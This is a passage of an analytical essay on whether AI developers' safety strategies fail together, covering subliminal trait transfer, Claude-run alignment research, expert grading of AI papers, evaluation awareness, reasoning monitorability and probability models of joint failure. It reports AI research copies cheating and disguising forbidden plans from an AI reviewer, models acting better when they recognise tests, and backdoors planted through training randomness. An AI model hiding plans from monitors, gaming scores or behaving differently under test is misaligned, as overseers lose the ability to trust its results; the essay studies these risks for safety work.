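A helper may also pass its own traits to the model it helps to train. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the work the following year. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often developed the same preference. They also got misalignment to pass from teacher to student.

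This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning a model that has had only its initial training on text. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two copies starting with the same parameters, so that the small changes that make the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers also make it more like the teacher in other ways. Filtering the data for suspicious content won't help, because the content is harmless.

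Later experiments also found the effect, but their results differ on how robust it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed it in a Qwen model. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student whose teacher had no such preference. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured the animal made the student less likely to favour it.

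Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original model unchanged. They found that the trait passed best when the addition was a medium size, and not at all when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the standing instructions the student saw. One student named the wolf in 98 per cent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent with none.

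Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then did get a trait to pass while training a whole model. They also got traits to pass between models that didn't share a base, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, those figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

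Those models had only about 160 million parameters, and other attempts at transfer between different models have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three traits between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of the teacher's base model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its comparison model.

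The risk of traits passing from one model to another is therefore clearly greatest when the models share a base, although a shared base doesn't guarantee it and a different one doesn't completely rule it out. The models usually do share a base when a developer trains one Claude model with another's help.

Tang and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to grading, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word or part of a word. The preference still passed to the student. Ordinary AI feedback conveys much less information, often just which of two answers is better, so traits may not pass as easily through ratings. A developer that relies on AI feedback should test whether they do.

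### Why one developer's models share faults, and how to show that they don't

Models from one developer may share faults through their base model, training data and graders. If the developer builds several models on the same base, each can inherit its weaknesses. If it trains different bases on similar text, they may learn the same errors and have the same gaps. And if one grading model rewards confident but wrong explanations, it pushes every model it trains toward producing them. These are good reasons to expect overlap, but its size has to be measured, and a developer could show that it is small.

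The developer could begin by planting 200 flaws in models or research code and having two checkers look for them. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should miss about two of the same flaws (one tenth of 20). If they miss 15 of the same flaws, the second checker has added very little. People or another company's model should design at least some of the flaws, because Claude might not think to plant the kind it misses.

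The developer could also give a grading model a harmless and distinctive preference, train a new model on its ratings, and check whether the new model has picked it up. Finally, it could repeat a finished audit with different checkers and publish what they found that Claude missed. These results would be much better evidence than a difference in two models' names or sizes.

Building its own helpers also has advantages for a developer. It knows how it trained them, can inspect their internals and can keep its research secret. An outside model could have faults that the developer cannot investigate, so replacing every Claude helper might reduce the overlap but make individual checks worse. It would make more sense to use outside models where several bets rely on the same Claude judgement.

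### Claude as the safety researcher

The newest dependency the bets share is their reliance on AI to do the research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February.

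Anthropic produced both figures. They cover its AI work in general, so they don't show how much of the safety research Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent, so a reviewer who uses that figure to judge how far Anthropic depends on Claude is relying on Claude's ratings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains how this can weaken a body of evidence even if no model is trying to sabotage it. In its example, an AI produces ten papers, each with some evidence that the AI's successor is not secretly pursuing its own aims. The ten papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than it appears. This can happen even if every paper reports its own results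 correctly.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and whole fields have been wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI models do the research, because the models share weights, data and training, and can produce far more papers than anyone can check for hidden links. These links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, the conclusions of all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it describes common-cause failure well.

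### What Anthropic's study found

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence for the benefits. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five copies of Claude worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and tried to improve on the result.

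Each copy tried to raise a score based on several public tests. For one test, with scores from 0 to 1, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so Claude couldn't succeed by doing very well on only one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

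The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a test Claude had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always did better than no treatment in an automated audit with longer conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

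A smaller experiment comes closer to the plan of using trusted models to align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on the audit to 65 per cent with about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about six or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how Sonnet 5 would cope with a much stronger model, or with one that was trying to deceive it.

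Claude also did much of the checking in the main study. One copy of Opus 4.8 read the researchers' code for rule-breaking, and after the runs another reviewed suspected cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most cases involved rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some copies tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

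The 2.4 per cent counts only cheating that Claude recognised as cheating. If the researcher and the reviewer shared a mistaken idea of what the rules allowed, the figure would leave out the resulting cheating. Some of the study's protections didn't depend on Claude's judgement. For example, the operating system kept the hidden test data out of reach, and fixed rules scored some of the tests. Chen and colleagues also forbade training on text from Claude or another leading model, which removed the most obvious route for subliminal learning.

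These protections work best for problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to those problems and warn that the results may not apply to research without clear tests, which includes much of the work on deception and oversight. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

### More bets, or more of the same bet?

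Automated research is cheap enough that it could make a portfolio much broader. Chen and colleagues estimate that one automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five copies working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, while one person would cost $1,200 for eight hours. A developer could afford to try methods it would otherwise drop as too speculative, and to repeat important experiments that people rarely have time to repeat.

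Left to itself, however, Claude mostly kept to well-known ideas. To reduce flattery, 98 per cent of its methods trained the model on its own less flattering answers. To reduce power-seeking, 95 per cent used one family of methods, which train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Starting Claude with ideas from human researchers didn't improve its results. If it made similar choices across a whole portfolio, a developer could run a hundred new experiments and gain very little extra independence.

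Chen and colleagues found a partial remedy. In two extra runs, they rejected any proposal that an AI judge didn't consider new enough. By that judge's scores, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas, and they did at least as well on the main tests as methods from ordinary runs. In the separate audit, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. A developer can therefore get some variety by asking for it, but it would still rely on an AI to decide what counts as different. It could spend part of what it saves on people, or on another company's models, to make that decision and check the results.

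## Testing the third shared condition: being able to judge what a model produces

A developer that gives its safety research to Claude still has to judge whether the results are right and whether a new model is safe to release. These are different kinds of judgement. The developer can check some results by redoing the work, whether or not Claude is honest. But a new model's behaviour during testing is poor evidence of what it would do when nobody is watching.

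The condition therefore has two parts:

- **Judging the work.** Is this proof, program or safety result correct?
- **Judging the model.** Do its test results show how it will behave in use?

Most bets need at least one of the two, as this table of provisional judgements shows.

| Bet | Judging the work | Judging the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Is the answer right? | Are the helper models honest? |
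| Process-oriented learning | Is each step sound? | Did the model really take these steps? |
| Automated safety research | Is the result correct and important? | Would the AI researcher sabotage it? |
| Audits before release | – | Will good behaviour in tests carry over to use? |
| Retraining after a warning sign | – | Has the fault gone, or only the sign of it? |
| Monitoring after release | Is this action harmful? | – |
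| Mechanistic interpretability | Is this reading of the internals correct? | Anthropic hopes it will answer this question for the other bets |

### Is checking easier than doing?

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a three-part plan: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate AI, and training models to do alignment research. All three need someone who can tell good work from bad. OpenAI expected this to get harder as models took on tasks such as writing large programs or scientific papers. But it believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. It therefore expected its researchers to move gradually from doing research to reviewing research done by AI.

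OpenAI had some evidence that AI can help people evaluate text. When a model wrote criticisms of summaries, people who read the criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped when other people had deliberately written summaries that looked plausible but were wrong.

Jan Leike, who helped write the plan, defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that in many parts of life, checking work is easier than doing it. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, employers can assess their staff's work in much less time than it takes to do, and spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess game.

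Leike's most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference that has twice had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of their decisions, and on 94 per cent for the highest-rated papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, because a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

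Both descriptions can be true because NeurIPS rejects most papers. If the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, each accepted about 11.5 per cent of all papers that the other rejected. If those made up half of the papers each committee accepted, its acceptance rate was 23 per cent. Two committees that chose papers at random at that rate would still agree 65 per cent of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 77 per cent agreement is about 0.35. The reviewers did far less work than the writers, and their decisions agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by enough for a developer to rely heavily on one review.

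Leike gave some exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is genuine. Many food supplements don't contain what the label claims, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. Reviewers may also do much worse when the author is trying to fool them. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. A reviewer who suspected that a program was dangerous couldn't safely run it to see what it did. Rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than checking it.

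Anthropic also used chess as an example in 2023, but to make the opposite point. A novice can rarely spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Leike's spectators can count the pieces, and if they misjudge the position, they will find out when the game ends. A developer deciding whether to train its next model on an AI's advice is more like the novice judging a single move, because it has to decide before it can see the results.

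### The client who can't tell

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main obstacle is the person who asks for the work. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. No expert can deliver this, but a less honest one can deliver something that looks right to the client and hide the problems.

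Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the position of a client who doesn't know what to ask for, can't tell which answers are good, and doesn't find out that the work has failed. Trial and error can't correct a failure that nobody notices. This is a serious problem for a portfolio like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because both companies rely heavily on trial and error.

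A later review of Wentworth's post accepts these risks but argues that he overlooked how much easier it is to understand an idea than to invent it. A developer could train an AI to explain its results as helpfully as possible. But the review adds that people who don't understand alignment can't easily test whether explanations that help in other fields also help in this one.

Wentworth recommends that people learn more about aligning systems much smarter than themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help. This advice fits badly with OpenAI's 2022 plan, because researchers who stop doing research and only review it may gradually lose the expertise they need to review it well.

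*A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of another post by Leike, contains a more mathematical version of the objection. One commenter imagines 2²⁰⁰ proposals that look good to a reviewer, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. An AI that picked at random from these proposals would find a working one about once in every 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Rewarding it for proposals that look good wouldn't improve those odds. Something else has to steer it towards proposals that work, as the wish to be right does for honest human researchers.

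Another commenter replied that the same counting would make nearly all human research worthless, and that it ignores the reviewer's skill. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often a convincing proposal would be wrong. But the example shows why a reviewer who handles honest mistakes well may do badly with work that an AI has optimised to pass review.

In the discussion, Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal without help. He was more optimistic that people with AI help would be better at judging proposals than at writing them. This position is more modest than the slogan that checking is easier than doing. He also pointed out that it is acceptable for a reviewer to reject good proposals, because more computing power will produce others, but not to accept bad ones.

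AI help is most convincing when it points out a specific flaw. If a model flags a line of a program as letting attackers in, someone can try the attack. Safety results are usually closer to a claim that a program has no flaws, which nobody can check as directly. And if Claude both writes and reviews a program, its review may miss the same flaws it missed while writing.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a personal essay from 2025, complains that OpenAI had become less open about these difficulties. In 2023, a year after publishing the experiment with summaries, OpenAI said that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", but its 2025 page cited the experiment as an example of a method that scales.

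The two statements don't strictly conflict, since AI-written criticisms are an attempt to solve the problem that OpenAI described in 2023. But the criticisms helped people judge summaries, which most people can do fairly well unaided, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that nobody can judge without help.

The essay's broader objection is that OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards. The company expects AI to help solve alignment, but doesn't know how capable an AI would have to be to do that, or whether an AI that capable could also cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had listed the same danger among the limitations of its 2022 plan.

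### Work that comes with a cheap check

How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on the kind of work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Another of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

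Formal proof is the best case for a safety researcher who has to judge a model's work. The author writes the proof in a language that a computer can read, and a fairly simple program checks every step. The check works however clever or dishonest the author is, so a developer could accept a proof from a model it didn't trust at all. But the program checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. A person still has to decide whether the theorem means what the developer intended, and nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive us" as a theorem. Wei's website has a similar gap, because a visitor can see that it works but not whether it is secure.

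Experiments with a fixed score are less certain but still fairly easy to check. In Claude's work on known faults in small models, for example, hidden tests measured each improvement. A researcher who argues that a much more capable model will stay honest can't run such a test, because that model doesn't exist yet.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith finds some comfort in commercial pressure. Companies also want to automate other work that is hard to judge, so they will put a lot of effort into judging it. But mistakes in that other work may matter less, and better ways of judging may come too late if AI research has already sped up. Carlsmith also thinks that some alignment research may be even harder to evaluate than work in other difficult fields.

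*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a related worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI to do research that they don't know how to do, it may just repeat their bad ideas. One possible way round this is to first automate the research that is easy to check, then use the results to build better tools for the rest. A reviewer can ask how much of a developer's automated research can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, and whether the developer's safety case depends on that part or on the rest.

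### When experts graded AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research that has no fixed score. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, without the papers or their results, and asked an original author of each paper to grade what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit.

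The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, which included fixing faults on rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failings.

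The experts could therefore still judge the work confidently, but they had spent months on the same question the agent tried to answer. Perhaps nobody will have that preparation for a new piece of safety research. The reviews took days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Their team spent over a hundred more hours reading the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong.

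Reviews that take this long would quickly become the bottleneck. Suppose a developer runs 100 agents that each finish a paper every six days, and an expert needs two days to review one. The developer would need about 33 experts reviewing full time, with no days off, to keep up.

Cheaper AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the people did. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, so it was right, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewer recognized bad papers or would have rejected any paper. The AI reviews also mixed the fatal flaws in with minor ones. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their papers, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer.

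The reviewers' task was easier because the agents did not appear to be deceptive. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments, and the agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence went against them. The study therefore shows that experts can recognise bad research by an AI that isn't trying to fool them. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the question, which may have made them harsher.

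Better agents would test the graders harder, because once a paper has no obvious faults, graders have to notice the subtle ones. Someone would then have to plant a few false results in good papers to measure how many the graders miss.

### When a model recognises a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Repeating the laboratory tests wouldn't have exposed it.

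A language model may learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to do so. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This doesn't mean that the model has bad aims, since a well-behaved model can recognise a test too.

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They counted how often the models acted covertly, for example by withholding or distorting important information. In their tests, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

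However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Some simple arithmetic shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests and misbehaves at a rate *m* the rest of the time, the tests will show a misbehaviour rate of

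(1 − r) × m.

If the model behaves well in the 90 per cent of tests it recognises and misbehaves in 10 per cent of the others, the measured misbehaviour rate will be 1 per cent. If its successor recognises 99 per cent of tests but otherwise behaves the same way, the measured rate will be 0.1 per cent. The developer would report a tenfold improvement, although both models would misbehave in 10 per cent of similar situations in real use.

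By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to limit what outside testers could learn. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's output so often included remarks about possibly being in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

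Evaluation awareness can weaken several bets at once. Behavioural tests, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) may use different prompts and staff, but they all stage situations for the model. If the model recognises what staged situations have in common, all three methods give reassuring results. Retraining after a warning sign is also weakened, because the developer uses similar tests to decide whether the retraining worked. The draft table for Anthropic counted the audits and the retraining as separate bets, but for this cause of failure they are nearly one bet.

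Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. This may help for a while, but Kirgis and colleagues write that hiding a test from capable models is becoming less and less feasible, which is partly why they told their agents about the evaluation. They could do this because they wanted the agents to do their best, but developers can't tell a model about a test of whether it will misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching.

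Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of the problem, as measuring car exhaust on the road did. But it detects misbehaviour only after the model has had a real opportunity to do harm, and a model could behave well until a better opportunity arose.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

Apollo Research and OpenAI found the models' awareness of being tested largely because the models wrote about it in their reasoning. Auditing, monitoring and process-oriented learning also depend on this written reasoning. It partly makes up for weak behavioural tests, because if a model behaves well but writes that it is doing so because of the test, the developer at least knows not to trust the result.

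That protection is shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Pachocki had already given reasons to expect this. The fall matters for much of OpenAI's portfolio because the company calls reading the reasoning its primary bet for checking alignment, though the fall doesn't show that Astra is hiding bad aims.

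A model whose reasoning is less readable could also look safer than it is. If it recognises as many tests as its predecessor but mentions them half as often, a developer that counts only written mentions will report that evaluation awareness has halved. The developer will also find fewer plans to cheat in the model's reasoning, even if the model makes as many as before. Developers should therefore publish how readable a model's reasoning is alongside any result that depends on reading it.

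A reviewer can ask which of the developer's bets would still work if the model's written reasoning disappeared. Tests of outcomes, such as checking whether a program contains a backdoor, would still work. Interpretability might too, since it examines the model's internal activity instead of its words.

### Is interpretability an independent check?

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that interpretability would distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one when both passed its hardest tests.

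Suppose a reviewer thinks a new model has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned in a way the tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance of being deceptively aligned and able to pass them. The model then passes every test. This rules out the second possibility, so the reviewer should raise the chance that the model is aligned from 60 to 86 per cent (60/70) and the chance that it is deceptively aligned from 10 to 14 per cent (10/70). More tests of the same kind won't change these figures, because an aligned model and a deceptive one would both pass.

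Suppose the developer has an interpretability method that catches 70 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 14 per cent to 5 per cent. But if the method catches only 5 per cent of deceptive models, a clean result is equally likely for both kinds of model, and the chance stays at 14 per cent. The value of the bet depends on how many deceptive models the method would catch, and nobody knows this for models that have learnt to deceive without anyone training them to.

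The number is hard to find because interpretability researchers need something to check their findings against. To identify a pattern of internal activity that goes with deception, they need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone. They can tell a model to lie or train one to deceive, but a model that learnt to deceive by itself might do so differently. They often test a pattern by strengthening or suppressing it and watching what the model does, but this checks interpretability against behaviour, the evidence that interpretability was supposed to check.

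Even a correct reading of a model's internals can mislead people. In an example from Wentworth, someone asks a language model whether they will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines its internals and correctly finds that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and its answer had nothing to do with the plan. The interpretability tool worked, but it was used only to check for deception.

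Large models have far too many patterns for people to examine them all. If Claude reads the results, its readings share some of the weaknesses of its other work.

Still, interpretability can supply evidence that behaviour alone can't. In tests for its 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. An ordinary audit could not have separated the model's awareness of being tested from its behaviour. But the researchers had to choose the right patterns and measured the effect with staged tests, so the experiment improved behavioural testing without providing a wholly separate check.

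A developer could measure how independent interpretability is with a blind trial. One team would train hidden aims into some models and leave others unchanged. Another team would try to tell them apart using only their internals, without seeing their behaviour or knowing how many had hidden aims. The unchanged models are needed to count false alarms. People outside the company should choose some of the aims, and the developer should not have used any of the models to improve the interpretability method.

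The trial would have to be quite large. Even if the second team caught all 30 of 30 models with hidden aims, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent, because a method that misses one in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). The measured miss rate would also apply only to aims that somebody had planted. Until a developer has run such a trial, a reviewer should record interpretability as partly dependent on behavioural tests.

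## Calculating the chance that all the bets fail

After finding that several bets depend on the same condition, a reviewer still has to work out how much protection the developer has lost. The calculation is short, but nobody has measured the probabilities it requires. The probabilities for AI bets in this section are therefore all invented, and they are useful mainly for seeing how much each input matters.

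### Four bets and one shared condition

Suppose a developer has four bets, any one of which would be enough to prevent the harm, and each has a 0.3 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

or a little under one in a hundred.

Now suppose that all four bets need people to be able to judge what a model produces, and that there is a 0.2 chance that people can't. If they can't, each bet fails with probability 0.9. If they can, each fails with probability 0.15. Any one bet is still as likely to fail as before:

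0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3.

Someone who assessed the bets one at a time would therefore see no difference between the two portfolios. But the chance that all four fail is now

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴ = 0.1312 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.132,

which is about sixteen times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the condition is false.

Each bet that fails makes the next more likely to fail. The first fails with probability 0.3. Its failure is evidence that people can't judge the model's work, and raises the chance of that from 20 to 60 per cent. The second bet then has a 0.6 chance of failing. If it fails too, the third has a 0.83 chance of failing, and if all three fail, the fourth has a 0.89 chance. The developer is then relying on a bet with a 0.11 chance of working, although its chance of failing was 0.3 before the other bets failed.

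The correlation between any two of these bets is their chance of failing together, minus what independence would give, divided by the largest value that difference could take:

(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 − 0.09) ≈ 0.43.

A correlation of 0.43 sounds moderate, but here it goes with a sixteenfold increase in the chance of losing everything.

This model treats the bets as independent once the reviewer knows whether the condition is true, but four teams in one company also share managers, budgets and computers. If the reviewer leaves out any shared condition, the calculated chance that all the bets fail will be too low.

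### What a fifth bet adds

If the developer adds a fifth bet of the same kind, the chance that all of them fail drops only from 0.132 to 0.118. If it instead adds an unrelated bet that fails half the time, the chance drops to 0.066. The developer would need seven more bets of the original kind to get below that figure. Adding an unrelated bet lowers the chance more than adding one similar bet, as long as the unrelated bet fails less than about 90 per cent of the time.

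The developer could also improve the bets it already has. The next table compares the options.

| Change | Each original bet fails | All bets fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.132 |
| Add a similar bet | 0.30 | 0.118 |
| Add an unrelated bet that fails half the time | 0.30 | 0.066 |
| Improve the four bets where the condition is true (0.15 to 0.05) | 0.22 | 0.131 |
| Improve them where it is false (0.9 to 0.6) | 0.24 | 0.026 |
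| Halve the chance that the condition is false | 0.23 | 0.066 |

Making the bets work better while the condition is true improves each one considerably but barely lowers the chance that they all fail. This should worry a reviewer, because it is the easiest kind of progress for researchers to demonstrate. They test their methods on today's models, whose work people can still mostly judge. Their results could keep improving for years with little change in the chance of joint failure.

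The unrelated bet must be able to prevent the harm by itself. This rules out Anthropic's research on societal impacts, even though that research shares few conditions with the company's other bets.

### More than one condition

Real bets depend on several conditions at once. To allow for this, the reviewer lists every combination of true and false conditions and estimates how likely each one is. Within each combination, the reviewer multiplies the bets' chances of failing, then adds up the results:

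P(all fail) = Σ P(combination) × P(bet 1 fails in it) × P(bet 2 fails in it) × …

Three conditions make eight combinations, which fit easily on a spreadsheet.

Suppose two of the four bets need gradual progress and the other two need trustworthy helper models. Each condition has a 0.2 chance of being false, and the bets otherwise behave as before. If the two conditions are independent, all four bets fail with probability 0.032, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

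But the conditions may not be independent, because a jump in capability could leave the helper models too far behind to be useful. If the probability that both conditions are false is 0.15, instead of the 0.04 that independence implies, the chance that all four bets fail is 0.10. The developer would lose most of what it gained by spreading its bets. Bets listed under different columns of a table can therefore still share a large risk.

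### When correlation helps

So far, one successful bet has been enough for the plan to work. If all four bets must succeed instead, the shared condition raises the plan's chance of success from 0.24 to 0.42.

| Bets that must succeed | Chance of success if independent | Chance with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| At least two | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| At least three | 0.65 | 0.71 |
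| All four | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The shared condition makes the bets more likely to all fail together, and also more likely to all succeed together. This hurts a portfolio, which needs only one bet to succeed, but helps a plan in which every part must succeed.

The 43 per cent figure for Google DeepMind's plan needs to be adjusted for correlation, because it assumed that Dickens's eight conditions were independent. If they tend to be true together, the chance that all eight are true is higher, up to 90 per cent. If they tend to conflict, it could be as low as 20 per cent. So a reviewer can't tell whether a correlation helps or hurts a developer without knowing which bets can replace one another and which are steps in the same plan.

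### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

It is tempting to ask a developer for the correlation between each pair of its bets and calculate the rest from that. With three or more bets, this doesn't work. Suppose bets A, B and C each fail half the time. Here are three ways they could be related:

- **All three fail with probability 0.25.** There are four equally likely outcomes: all three fail, only A fails, only B fails, or only C fails.
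- **All three fail with probability 0.125.** The bets are independent.
- **All three never fail together.** There are four equally likely outcomes: none fails, A and B fail, A and C fail, or B and C fail.

In every version, any two bets both fail a quarter of the time, as two independent bets would, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the chance that all the bets fail could be twice what the developer thinks, or zero. The reviewer can't tell which from the correlations, so it is better to ask what would make the bets fail and calculate the chance from those causes.

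### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have had to deal with joint failure for decades. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline for modeling it to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives vibration, contaminants and improper maintenance as typical examples. Each of the two hospital generators in the basement failed in about two power cuts in a hundred, once through a fault of its own and once because of a flood. Beta was therefore about a half. If common causes dominate, the chance that all the components fail is roughly

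beta × the chance that one component fails.

For the four AI bets, a beta of 0.44 gives 0.44 × 0.3, or the same 0.132 as before. But the two models differ on how much extra bets help. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the method's assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Adding similar bets, however many, would then barely lower the chance that they all fail. In the shared-condition model, each bet still has a one in ten chance of surviving when the shared condition holds, so each extra bet helps slightly.

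The beta factor is better suited to a condition that every bet needs, such as the safeguards being switched on, and the shared-condition model to one that weakens bets to different degrees. Engineers can estimate beta from records of past failures of similar equipment, but nobody has comparable records for safety research.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Two generators can break down for different reasons, but two research methods may both fail because the people who developed them made the same mistake. The best-known experiment on shared mistakes comes from software engineering.

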